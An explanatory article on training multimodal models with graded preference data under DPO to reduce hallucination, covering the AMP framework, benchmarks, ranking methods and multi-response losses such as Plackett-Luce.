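# Graded preference data in direct preference optimisation of multimodal models

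## Preference pairs, hallucination and the case for more than two levels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Researchers developed DPO on text and now also apply it to multimodal models, which here means language models that also take images or video as input and answer in text. Its main use in these models is to reduce hallucination, meaning content in a response that the image or video does not support.

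By convention, preference data contain two responses per prompt. Graded preference data contain three or more, ordered from best to worst, and each position in that order is a level. *Automated Multi-level Preference for MLLMs* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study on training multimodal models with graded data, and its framework is called AMP.

### From an image to a sentence

AMP starts from LLaVA-v1.5, an open multimodal model that joins an image encoder (ViT-L/14) to a language model (Vicuna). The encoder cuts the picture into squares 14 pixels wide and turns each square into a vector, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. A small connecting layer then projects these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. In a related model, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented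 RLHF*, used a single linear layer for this. From that point the language model processes the image much as if it were a run of extra words in front of the question, and it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The log-probability of a whole response is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here x is the image together with the question, y is the response and π is the model.

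This procedure never checks a word against the picture. The model may predict "roof" after "two bicycles on the" only because sentences about camper vans often continue that way. Sun and colleagues also blame the training data. Text-only language models wrote much of it, and it includes their mistakes. Whoever writes an example answer also doesn't know what the trained model can make out in the image, so copying such answers teaches the model to guess. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) saw this in *RLHF-V* when they fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long image descriptions from GPT-4V, a much stronger model at the time. The share of responses in which human judges found a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. This is one reason to train on comparisons that include bad responses.

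An object hallucination names something that is not in the image. An attribute hallucination gives a real object the wrong colour, shape or state. A relation hallucination misstates the position of things or the link between them, and a counting hallucination gets the number wrong. When annotators corrected about 1,400 responses for Yu and colleagues, most of the errors were not invented objects. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5% and attributes for 10.0%, with actions and miscellaneous errors making up the rest. The average response was about 64 words long and needed 2.65 corrections, so a typical description contained several errors.

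Those models date from 2023, but even the strongest recent models still misread pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 recent models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, so these rates do not carry over to everyday use. Counting looks especially hard. For 61.8% of the counting items in *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed in all three runs. These results predate the addition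 of GPT-6 Astra to the benchmark.

### How DPO learns from a pair

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to train on comparisons, developers fit a separate reward model to human choices and then train the language model to score well on it. Sun and colleagues brought RLHF to multimodal models with 10,000 human comparisons, collected for $3,000, in which annotators picked the response with fewer hallucinations. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary.

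Their derivation begins with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Suppose each response has a hidden reward r(x, y). The probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

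Training should raise the reward without pulling the model far from where it started. The starting point is the reference model, a frozen copy, and the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

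$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for a language model. But the equation can also run backwards, from the model to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

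Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other, the awkward term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of the response. Call it u(y), and write π_θ for the model in training:

$$u(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

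Putting u into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big)$$

At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose, for example, that training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 8. With β = 0.1, the margin between the implicit rewards is 1 and the loss is 0.31. With β = 0.5, the same changes give a margin of 5 and a loss under 0.01, so further changes in the same direction would barely reduce the loss. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

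The same margin determines how strongly each pair affects the model's update. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so a pair that the model already separates clearly has very little effect. The same holds for a multimodal model, with the image as part of x.

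### One photograph, four captions

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their data with a photograph of a white motorhome parked on a street with two bicycles mounted on the back. Four hypothetical captions for such a photograph could be graded from S (best) to C (worst).

| Level | Caption | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| S | A white motorhome is on a street with two bicycles on its back. | 0 |
| A | A white motorhome is on a street with two bicycles on its roof. | 1 (relation) |
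| B | A blue motorhome is on a street with two bicycles on its roof. | 2 (relation, attribute) |
| C | A blue motorhome is on a street with three bicycles on its roof and a dog beside it. | 4 (relation, attribute, counting, object) |

An ordinary preference dataset might keep S as the chosen response and C as the rejected one. This discards captions A and B, along with the information that A is nearly right. The label also doesn't show how much worse C is or where it goes wrong, so it would be the same if the dog were the only mistake.

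DPO can therefore lower the loss in several ways. The model could learn that there is no dog, that the motorhome is white, or merely that shorter captions are preferred, since S is shorter than C. Yu and colleagues divide the difference between two responses into the behaviour people actually prefer, shallow features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. One overall label mixes all three. The gradient weight also shrinks as the margin grows, so if the dog alone produces a margin of 3, the pair loses most of its influence before training has done much about the roof. Comparing S with A doesn't offer these shortcuts, because the two captions differ in only one word.

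More levels are not necessarily the cure. Yu and colleagues start from the same complaint, but instead of adding levels, they had people correct the wrong segments of a response and gave those segments extra weight in the loss. They are sceptical of overall rankings because annotators often cannot agree on how to rank two long responses with different strengths and flaws, and even a clear ranking does not show what the right answer was. The motorhome captions are easy to rank because each one repeats the errors of the caption above it. Real captions are harder, since one may get a colour wrong while another leaves out a bicycle, and it is not obvious which is worse. Anyone who wants graded data therefore needs a reliable way to order such responses.

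### AMP's two hypotheses

Four captions allow six comparisons. Three are between adjacent levels (S over A, A over B, B over C), and three are cross-level, meaning they skip at least one level (S over B, A over C, S over C). Zhang and colleagues make a separate claim for each group, and both claims are best treated as hypotheses.

They claim that comparing adjacent levels teaches finer distinctions because the gaps are smaller. In their example, people are boarding a bus. The best caption describes three people and a destination display that is not fully legible, and the worst describes two people and a perfectly clear display. A model could separate those two by the number of people alone. The middle caption also describes three people but wrongly reports an arrival time on the display, so telling it from the best one depends much more on reading the display. If the claim is right, S over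 A should be a better training pair than S over C. Less intuitively, B over C could be a better pair than A over C, even though A is a better caption than B. However, close pairs are presumably the easiest to put in the wrong order, and a mislabelled pair trains the model towards the error.

According to Zhang and colleagues, cross-level comparisons help because they expose the model to more kinds of error. With adjacent comparisons alone, the correct caption, S, is compared only with A, and never directly with captions that include the wrong colour, the third bicycle or the dog. Adding S over B and S over C supplies those comparisons. This is the less obvious of the two claims, because the extra pairs contain no new information about the order, since S over B already follows from S over A and A over B. Any benefit has to come from how training uses the pairs, which depends on how one builds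 a loss from more than two responses.

The two claims are in slight tension, since one holds that pairs with a wide gap are poor training examples and the other adds such pairs back in. They are consistent only if wide comparisons supplement narrow ones rather than replace them. Going from three comparisons to six also doubles the number of terms in the loss, so an improvement might come from any additional training signal, not specifically from the wide comparisons.

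### How researchers count hallucinations

Five benchmarks carry most of the evidence, and they measure rather different things.

Object HalBench tests only for hallucinated objects. In the version that Yu and colleagues use, a model describes 300 photographs from COCO, a large collection of images with labelled everyday objects, in response to eight different prompts. ChatGPT extracts the objects mentioned in each description, and a script can then compare them with the labels. This gives two CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) scores. CHAIR_S is the share of descriptions with at least one false object, and CHAIR_I is the share of all object mentions that are false. Only caption C could count as hallucinated on this test, because of its dog. Papers also run the test differently under the same name. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) uses 500 images and exact word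 matching, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

AMBER, from *AMBER* (2023), has 1,004 images with human annotations and adds a measure of what a description leaves out. Write R for the set of objects in the response and G for the set of annotated objects in the image:

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap G|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|G|}$$

If the annotators listed a motorhome, a street, a bicycle and a tree, Caption C, which mentions the first three and a dog, has a CHAIR of 25% and a coverage of 75%. The caption "A motorhome" has a perfect CHAIR of 0 but a coverage of only 25%. Without coverage, a model could look more truthful just by saying less, so *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) pairs every hallucination rate with a measure of informativeness. AMBER's Hal score is the share of responses with a CHAIR above zero, and its Cog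 score tracks mentions of absent objects that people would be likely to imagine in the scene. AMBER also reports accuracy and F1 on a separate set of yes/no questions.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, a benchmark consisting entirely of yes/no questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half concern objects that are present. Depending on the setting, the absent objects are chosen at random, from objects that are common across the dataset, or, in the adversarial setting, from objects that often appear alongside those in the image. Each of the three settings has six questions for each of 500 images, or 3,000 questions. The full benchmark repeats this over three image collections, for a total of 27,000 questions (*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, 2025). A model that always answers yes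 gets 50% accuracy but an F1 score of 66.7, so the share of yes answers is worth checking too. POPE does not measure which objects a model would mention unprompted in a long description.

MMHal-Bench tests for more than object hallucinations. Sun and colleagues wrote 96 open questions, one per image, covering eight types that include attributes, counting, spatial relations and things absent from the image. They kept questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6 without seeing the image, using a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer. Grades of 0, 1 and 2 indicate a hallucination, and papers report the average grade and the hallucination rate. With 96 questions, one answer changes that rate by about one percentage point. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample, but Yu and colleagues found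 GPT-4's grading unreliable because the written annotations are incomplete, and used human judges for the hallucination rate. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can score well.

MRHal-Bench extends this kind of grading to conversations. Zhang and colleagues built it alongside AMP from 105 dialogues of 2 to 5 rounds (2.99 on average), with questions on attributes, description, existence, counting, reasoning and spatial relations. They report every result as both a cumulative figure, which pools all rounds of all dialogues, and a mean figure, which averages within each dialogue first and then across dialogues. If a two-round dialogue has one hallucinated answer and a five-round dialogue has none, the cumulative rate is one in seven, or 14%, and the mean rate is 25%. The mean gives each answer in a short dialogue more weight.

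## Producing and ranking responses of different quality

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a judge who compares every pair makes one judgement for two responses, six for four and ten for five. Sun and colleagues paid about $0.30 per comparison. At that price, comparing every pair among five responses would cost $3 per prompt, or $30,000 for 10,000 prompts. Sorting needs fewer comparisons, and scoring each response separately needs only K judgements, so the cost is manageable. Judges' mistakes are a harder problem than cost, and a longer ranking gives judges more chances to make them.

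### Circular preferences

To measure noise in preference annotations, Zhang and colleagues had three multimodal models respond to prompts from ShareGPT4V, a set of images with detailed captions. People and GPT-4V then compared the responses in pairs. About 14% of the human annotations and 11% of GPT-4V's were circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, so no ranking could satisfy all three comparisons.

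These rates probably understate the problem, because mistakes can also produce a ranking that is consistent but wrong. Suppose that the true order is A, B, C and that each comparison goes wrong independently with probability e. A circle appears if the comparison of A with C is the only wrong one, or if it is the only right one:

$$P(\text{circular}) = e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

A 14% rate of circular rankings then implies that about 17% of human comparisons are wrong, and a rate of 11% implies 13% for GPT-4V. With 17% wrong, all three comparisons are correct only 58% of the time. Another 14% of cases are circular, and the remaining 28% give a consistent but wrong ranking. For four responses, the chance that all six comparisons are correct drops to 33%. These estimates are rough, since real mistakes probably cluster on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart.

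Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found signs of such clustering in text-only comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular in 4.0% of cases when the three models it judged differed clearly in quality, but in 8.5% when all three were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the rate stayed between 21% and 23%, close to the 25% expected by chance. This is a problem for graded data, which deliberately include responses of similar quality.

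### Two ways to generate an order in advance

AMP mostly avoids these judgements by using models of different ability to write the responses, which gives a presumed order of quality before anyone compares them. Zhang and colleagues require this order to be right in most cases. They also require the responses to share a style, because if the styles differed, the model could learn to prefer a style rather than accuracy.

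Multi-size Expert Generation (MEG) ranks responses by the size of the model that produced them, because larger models tend to perform better. It gives the same image and question to LLaVA models with 2, 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, and ranks a reference answer from an existing dataset above all of their responses. Using a single family of models keeps the style similar. The main experiments use four of the five possible responses: the reference answer (level S), followed by those of the 13B (A), 7B (B) and 2B (C) models.

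Incremental Generation (IG) keeps the model size fixed and varies the training data. For K levels, it splits a fine-tuning dataset into K − 2 equal parts. One copy of the model trains on the first part, the next copy on the first two parts, and so on. The copies' responses, the original model's response and the reference answer make up the K levels. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000 image-text pairs, which gave them five levels with the original model's response at the bottom.

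A model with more parameters or more training data does not always give a better answer to a particular question. In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4V rate the responses of many models for faithfulness to the image, on a scale from 1 to 5. LLaVA-v1.5-13B averaged 3.63 and the 7B version 3.54, so the smaller model presumably gave the better answer quite often. For an enlarged version of the data, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) report the reverse order in *VLFeedback*, with averages of 2.87 for the 13B model and 3.58 for the 7B model. Each model answered a different random selection of prompts, so the averages are not exactly comparable. Still, they suggest that model size is a weak guide to how individual responses rank.

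### An automatic check against the reference answer

Zhang and colleagues therefore correct the presumed order automatically. Their check extracts the nouns from the reference answer and each response, leaving out words such as "image", "beauty" and "background". It extends each noun to the longest phrase around it, called a noun chunk, so "motorhome" might become "a white motorhome". The text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, then turns each chunk into a vector. Phrases with similar meanings should have vectors that point in similar directions.

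Let v₁ to v_M be the vectors for the chunks in the reference answer, and w₁ to w_N those for the chunks in a response. For each reference chunk, the check finds the most similar chunk in the response and counts a match if the similarity exceeds 0.85:

$$s_m = \max_n \frac{v_m \cdot w_n}{\lVert v_m \rVert\, \lVert w_n \rVert}, \qquad \text{Acc} = \frac{\text{number of chunks with } s_m > 0.85}{M}$$

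The accuracy, Acc, is the share of reference chunks that have a match. The check repeats the calculation with the whole sentences that contain the chunks, to capture actions and relations between objects, and averages the two results. The response with the highest accuracy ranks first, and the similarity scores break ties.

In this example, caption S of the motorhome photograph is the reference answer, and captions A, B and C are the responses. The similarities in this table are invented for illustration.

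| Part of the reference answer | Best match in A | Best match in B | Best match in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a white motorhome" | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| "a street" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "two bicycles on its back" | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Whole sentence | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| **Chunk accuracy** | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| **Sentence accuracy** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average accuracy** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
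| **Average similarity** | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Caption C ranks last because of its low accuracy. A and B both have perfect accuracy, and A ranks first because its similarity is higher. This order is right, but A and B both contain errors. They still get perfect accuracy because "a blue motorhome" is similar enough to "a white motorhome" to pass the threshold.

The dog in caption C has no effect on the chunk scores because the formula measures how much of the reference answer appears in the response, not how much of the response is supported by the reference answer. A response that repeated caption S word for word and then added "A dog sits beside it" would score a perfect 1.00 on every measure and rank above caption A. This is a strange property in a tool for reducing hallucination, but it may do limited harm in practice if models that invent objects also tend to miss or misdescribe real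 ones.

The check also compares the response only with the reference answer, not with the image, so a true detail that is missing from the reference answer gets no credit, and a response that repeats an error in the reference answer does. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that language models wrote some of their reference answers, which may contain hallucinations that are hard to notice. For 2,000 training dialogues, human annotators chose the best of five models' responses as the reference answer, and discarded the example if even that one contained a hallucination.

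CLIP can also compare a response directly with the image. According to *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025), CLIP-DPO ranks responses this way and keeps pairs that are far apart in the ranking but similar in length. The ranking doesn't require a reference answer, but the filtering discards the close pairs that AMP is designed to use.

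### How much the ranking matters

Zhang and colleagues tested the check by training LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the same kinds of responses with different rankings. These are the results on MMHal-Bench.

| Responses | Ranking | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG | Presumed order, unchecked | 2.79 | 0.49 |
| MEG | GPT-4V | 2.87 | 0.44 |
| MEG | Automatic check | 3.17 | 0.35 |
| IG | Presumed order, unchecked | 2.80 | 0.48 |
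| IG | Automatic check | 3.12 | 0.41 |

For MEG, a better ranking cut the hallucination rate from 49% to 35%. The automatic check's lead over GPT-4V is less certain, because it amounts to about nine of the benchmark's 96 questions, and each rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. The automatic check also did better on MRHal-Bench, where the cumulative hallucination rates were 29% for the unchecked order, 25% for GPT-4V's ranking and 20% for the check.

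GPT-4V's ranking gave the better result on the conversation part of LLaVA-Bench, a more general benchmark (92.3 against 89.7). Zhang and colleagues had asked GPT-4V to consider helpfulness as well as faithfulness, so it ranked responses by somewhat different criteria. GPT-4V also dates from 2023. The experiment supports checking the presumed order, but it is weak evidence that comparing texts works better than a good judge with access to the image.

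### Building a ranking by adding errors

Even a perfect judge could not rank some responses. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (Blume, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an empty table with two captions, "A bowl of fruit on a table" and "A pitcher of water on a table". Each caption describes something that isn't there, and neither is clearly better. Ranking one above the other adds noise to the training data.

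Listing the errors in each caption makes this comparison precise. One caption is more faithful than another if the other contains all of its errors and at least one more. In the empty table example, neither list contains the other, so the captions are incomparable. Sampled responses may therefore have only a partial order, in which some pairs cannot be ranked.

Blume and colleagues obtain a total order by constructing it. A language model starts with an accurate caption c₁ and adds one error to make c₂. It then adds another error to c₂ to make c₃, keeping the earlier one, and continues in the same way:

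$$\text{Errors}(c_1) \subsetneq \text{Errors}(c_2) \subsetneq \dots \subsetneq \text{Errors}(c_n)$$

Captions S, A and B of the motorhome form a chain of this kind. Caption C continues it, but adds two errors at once.

The real chains describe videos. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first writes a detailed caption using the video and human-written captions, since a short caption contains too few facts to alter. A program then works out which types of error could apply and picks one at random. Claude adds that error and keeps the rest of the caption the same, or declines if the error does not fit. This produced about 8,000 training chains from each of two video collections.

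When Claude was free to choose the error type, it mostly changed objects and their attributes. Training on chains with random error types instead raised the model's score for caption relevance from 7.48 to 7.67 out of 10, and its score for getting events in the right order from 7.62 to 7.93.

Blume and colleagues inspected 100 chains and found that 89 kept their intended order. In eight of the 11 failures, the starting caption already contained an error. The other three came from the process of adding errors, a rate that compares well with the estimated error rates of human rankings.

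They also compared caption chains with four other ways of making preference data. In error injection, a language model writes several bad captions from the correct one, each with a single independent error. The other three methods start from five captions written by the model being trained, PerceptionLM-1B. Depending on the method, a second language model, GPT-OSS-20B, then improves each caption, compares the captions in pairs, or splits them into claims and checks each claim. The last method is adapted from RLAIF-V. GPT-OSS-20B also graded the trained models' captions from 1 to 10.

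| Training data | Relevance | Descriptiveness | Order of events | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption chains | 5.27 | 4.92 | 5.75 | 8.47 |
| Error injection | 4.90 | 4.62 | 5.38 | 8.46 |
| Improved responses | 5.07 | 4.92 | 5.32 | 7.61 |
| Compared responses | 5.12 | 4.71 | 5.47 | 8.60 |
| Checked claims (RLAIF-V) | 5.13 | 4.83 | 5.52 | 8.57 |

The chains did best on relevance and the order of events and tied for first on descriptiveness. The margins are small compared with the overall gain, since PerceptionLM scored only 3.65 for relevance before training. The advantage over error injection is the most surprising result, because captions with a single error are closer to the correct caption than those far down a chain and so might be expected to be better training examples. However, only the caption chains were paired with a loss that uses the full ranking, so some of their advantage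 may come from the loss rather than the data.

### Scores from an AI judge

The data for Silkie come from another approach, in which an AI judge scores each response separately. For each of about 80,000 prompts, Li and colleagues collected responses from four models drawn at random from a pool of 12. GPT-4V received the image and rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics. Li and colleagues ranked the responses by their average rating and included every pair in the training data except those with tied scores.

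Scoring each response separately cannot produce a circular ranking, because numbers always have a consistent order. It also costs only about $0.004 per prompt. The VLFeedback version has 82,400 prompts and 399,400 pairs, or 4.8 per prompt. Four responses allow six pairs, so ties removed about a fifth of the possible pairs.

Because this ranking averages ratings for helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics, it does not strictly order responses by hallucination. A response rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33, so it ranks above a more faithful but less helpful response rated 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4.00.

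GPT-4V's judgements matched those of human annotators on 83.1% of the 100 comparisons that Li and colleagues checked for Silkie, but on only 76% of 200 comparisons for VLFeedback. The annotators agreed with one another at the same 76% rate, which is not a very high standard. Two judges who each got 14% of comparisons wrong, independently, would agree that often. That error rate is close to those implied by the circular preferences in Zhang and colleagues' study.

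Some of GPT-4V's mistakes came from misreading the image. One question was whether there was an analogue clock with a white frame on the wall. All the human annotators agreed that there was, but GPT-4V gave the correct answer a 1 for faithfulness and the wrong answer a 5. Li and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4V favours long answers. It rated its own responses higher on average than any other model's, which may partly reflect a preference for its own way of writing.

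Even so, the ratings worked better than simple rules. Training Qwen-VL-Chat on them produced the Silkie model and raised its MMHal-Bench score from 2.89 to 3.02. When Li and colleagues instead always treated GPT-4V's response as the chosen one, the score fell to 2.81, and when they always chose the longest response, it fell to 2.59. Ranking responses by which model wrote them was less reliable than judging the responses themselves, and AMP's unchecked rankings have the same weakness.

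A judge can also check existing data. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini examine each preference pair together with its image. The pair stays if either judge approves it. If both reject it, LLaVA-1.5-7B rewrites the chosen response and GPT-4.1-mini checks the result. Requiring only one approval is lenient, but unlike AMP's check, this method can catch an error in the reference answer. For graded data, checking the K − 1 adjacent pairs would be enough in principle.

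### When a better response is hard to learn

Correctly ranked responses may still be of little use for training. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO struggles with off-policy responses, which they define as those to which the reference model gives at most a tiny probability. A reference answer written by a person or by GPT-4V will often be off-policy, however accurate it is.

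This is because the exact solution to the DPO objective multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor that depends on the reward. A response that starts with almost no probability therefore tends to end with almost none. Suppose the model's own caption has a log-probability of −24, and a better caption with unfamiliar wording has one of −80. With β = 0.1, raising the better caption's log-probability by 30, to −50, gives it an implicit reward of 3. If the log-probability of the model's own caption stays the same, the gradient weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. The pair then has little further effect on training, although the better caption is still about 200 billion times less probable than the model's own.

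Yang and colleagues go further and say that DPO can never learn a strictly off-policy response, and *P²-DPO* (2026) repeats the argument. This holds only in the limit where the reference model gives the response zero probability. Real language models give every response some probability, so it is more accurate to say that DPO can hardly learn such a response.

Their measurements support this weaker version. In 200 responses that GPT-4V had substantially revised, DPO barely changed the log-probabilities of the revised text. Their method, OPA-DPO, adds a step before DPO to fix this. The model first writes its own responses, and GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected responses and the reference answers then makes both more probable. DPO uses this fine-tuned model as its reference model. OPA-DPO also gives more weight to severe errors.

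The table shows the results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B with 4,800 training examples.

| Training | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

Either step alone lowers the AMBER hallucination rate to about 23%, and using both halves that rate. Coverage is almost the same with and without the fine-tuning step before DPO, so the further reduction does not come from the model mentioning fewer real objects. For the 13B model, adding the fine-tuning step lowered the rate from 27.5% to 12.8%, but coverage fell from 50.4% to 48.3%.

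Using only the model's own responses would avoid the off-policy problem, but even the best of them may contain hallucinations. If all four sampled captions do, training makes a hallucinated caption more probable. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, therefore train a classifier to label each response as hallucinated or not, and keep only prompts with at least one response of each kind. If the classifier is right, the chosen response is free of hallucinations, but the binary labels lose the grades in between. Yu, Xu and colleagues also doubt that simple rules, such as counting errors, can capture how bad a hallucination is, and this doubt applies to caption chains too.

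AMP's data fall between on-policy and off-policy. When MEG supplies data for the 7B model, only the level B response comes from that model, but the 13B and 2B models belong to the same family, so their wording may not differ much from its own. IG ranks the original model's response lowest, so every comparison with that response lowers the probability of errors the model actually makes. In both MEG and IG, the top-ranked reference answer is the most likely to be off-policy.

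Caption chains look worse on this count, since another model writes both the captions and the errors. Yet they scored higher on relevance and the order of events than the three methods based on PerceptionLM's own captions. Blume and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the ranking task and to an extra loss term that directly raises the probability of the correct caption, much as the fine-tuning step does in OPA-DPO. They suggest that future work could add errors to captions written by the model being trained. This would keep the total order and bring the wording closer to the model's own, although the errors would still not be ones the model makes itself.

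## Turning a ranking into a training loss

DPO defines a loss for one pair of responses, but the ranking S over A over B over C contains six pairs, and there is more than one sensible way to combine them. The choice affects how training changes the probability of the middle captions. For example, the probability of caption A, which is nearly right, can rise, fall or stay the same.

### Four losses for the same four captions

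The simplest option is to apply DPO to each adjacent pair and add up the results. Write ℓ(w, l) for the DPO loss when w beats l:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adj}} = \ell(S,A)+\ell(A,B)+\ell(B,C)$$

The all-pairs loss adds the three cross-level comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adj}} + \ell(S,B)+\ell(A,C)+\ell(S,C)$$

This is the core of AMP's multi-level loss, which also includes a likelihood term for the best response. Before AMP, Rafailov and colleagues used the same idea in an experiment on film reviews. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and made all six pairs from each set.

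In equations 5 and 7 of the AMP paper, Zhang and colleagues define the multi-level loss as minus a sum of DPO losses, but each DPO loss already contains a minus sign. An implementation that minimised this loss as written would train the model to prefer the worse response in every pair. The second line of equation 5 writes out the same sum with the correct sign, so the extra minus looks like an error in the notation and not in the training.

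A different approach treats the whole set as one contest that the best caption should win:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = -\log\frac{e^{u(S)}}{e^{u(S)}+e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}+e^{u(C)}}$$

This best-against-the-rest loss is a special case of a method for text models in *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024). The general version uses a set of accepted responses and a set of rejected ones, and its numerator sums over all the accepted responses. With one response in each set, it reduces to ordinary DPO. The best-against-the-rest loss uses all four captions but ignores the order of A, B and C.

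The Plackett-Luce loss keeps the full order without breaking it into pairs.

### From DPO to Plackett-Luce

The Plackett-Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. A judge picks the best of the four captions, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each stage, the probability of picking a caption is proportional to e raised to its reward. The probability of the whole ranking is the product over the stages:

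$$p(S\succ A\succ B\succ C) = \frac{e^{r_S}}{e^{r_S}+e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

A fourth factor is unnecessary because the judge picks the last remaining caption with probability 1. With only two captions, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

The rest of the derivation follows the one for pairs. Since r(x, y) = u(y) + β log Z(x),

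$$e^{r(x,y)} = Z(x)^{\beta}\, e^{u(y)}$$

The normaliser enters only through the factor Z(x)^β, which appears in the numerator of every stage and in every term of the denominator. At the second stage, for example,

$$\frac{Z(x)^{\beta}e^{u(A)}}{Z(x)^{\beta}\big(e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}+e^{u(C)}\big)} = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}+e^{u(C)}}$$

The same cancellation works at each stage, however many captions remain, because all of them answer the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general result that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the probability of every ranking unchanged. Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the loss for K responses, numbered from best to worst:

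$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big[\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{u(y_j)} - u(y_k)\Big]$$

The first term of this sum is the best-against-the-rest loss. *STAIF* (2026), a text-only method for following complex instructions, derives that loss by stopping after the first choice and leaving the other responses unranked.

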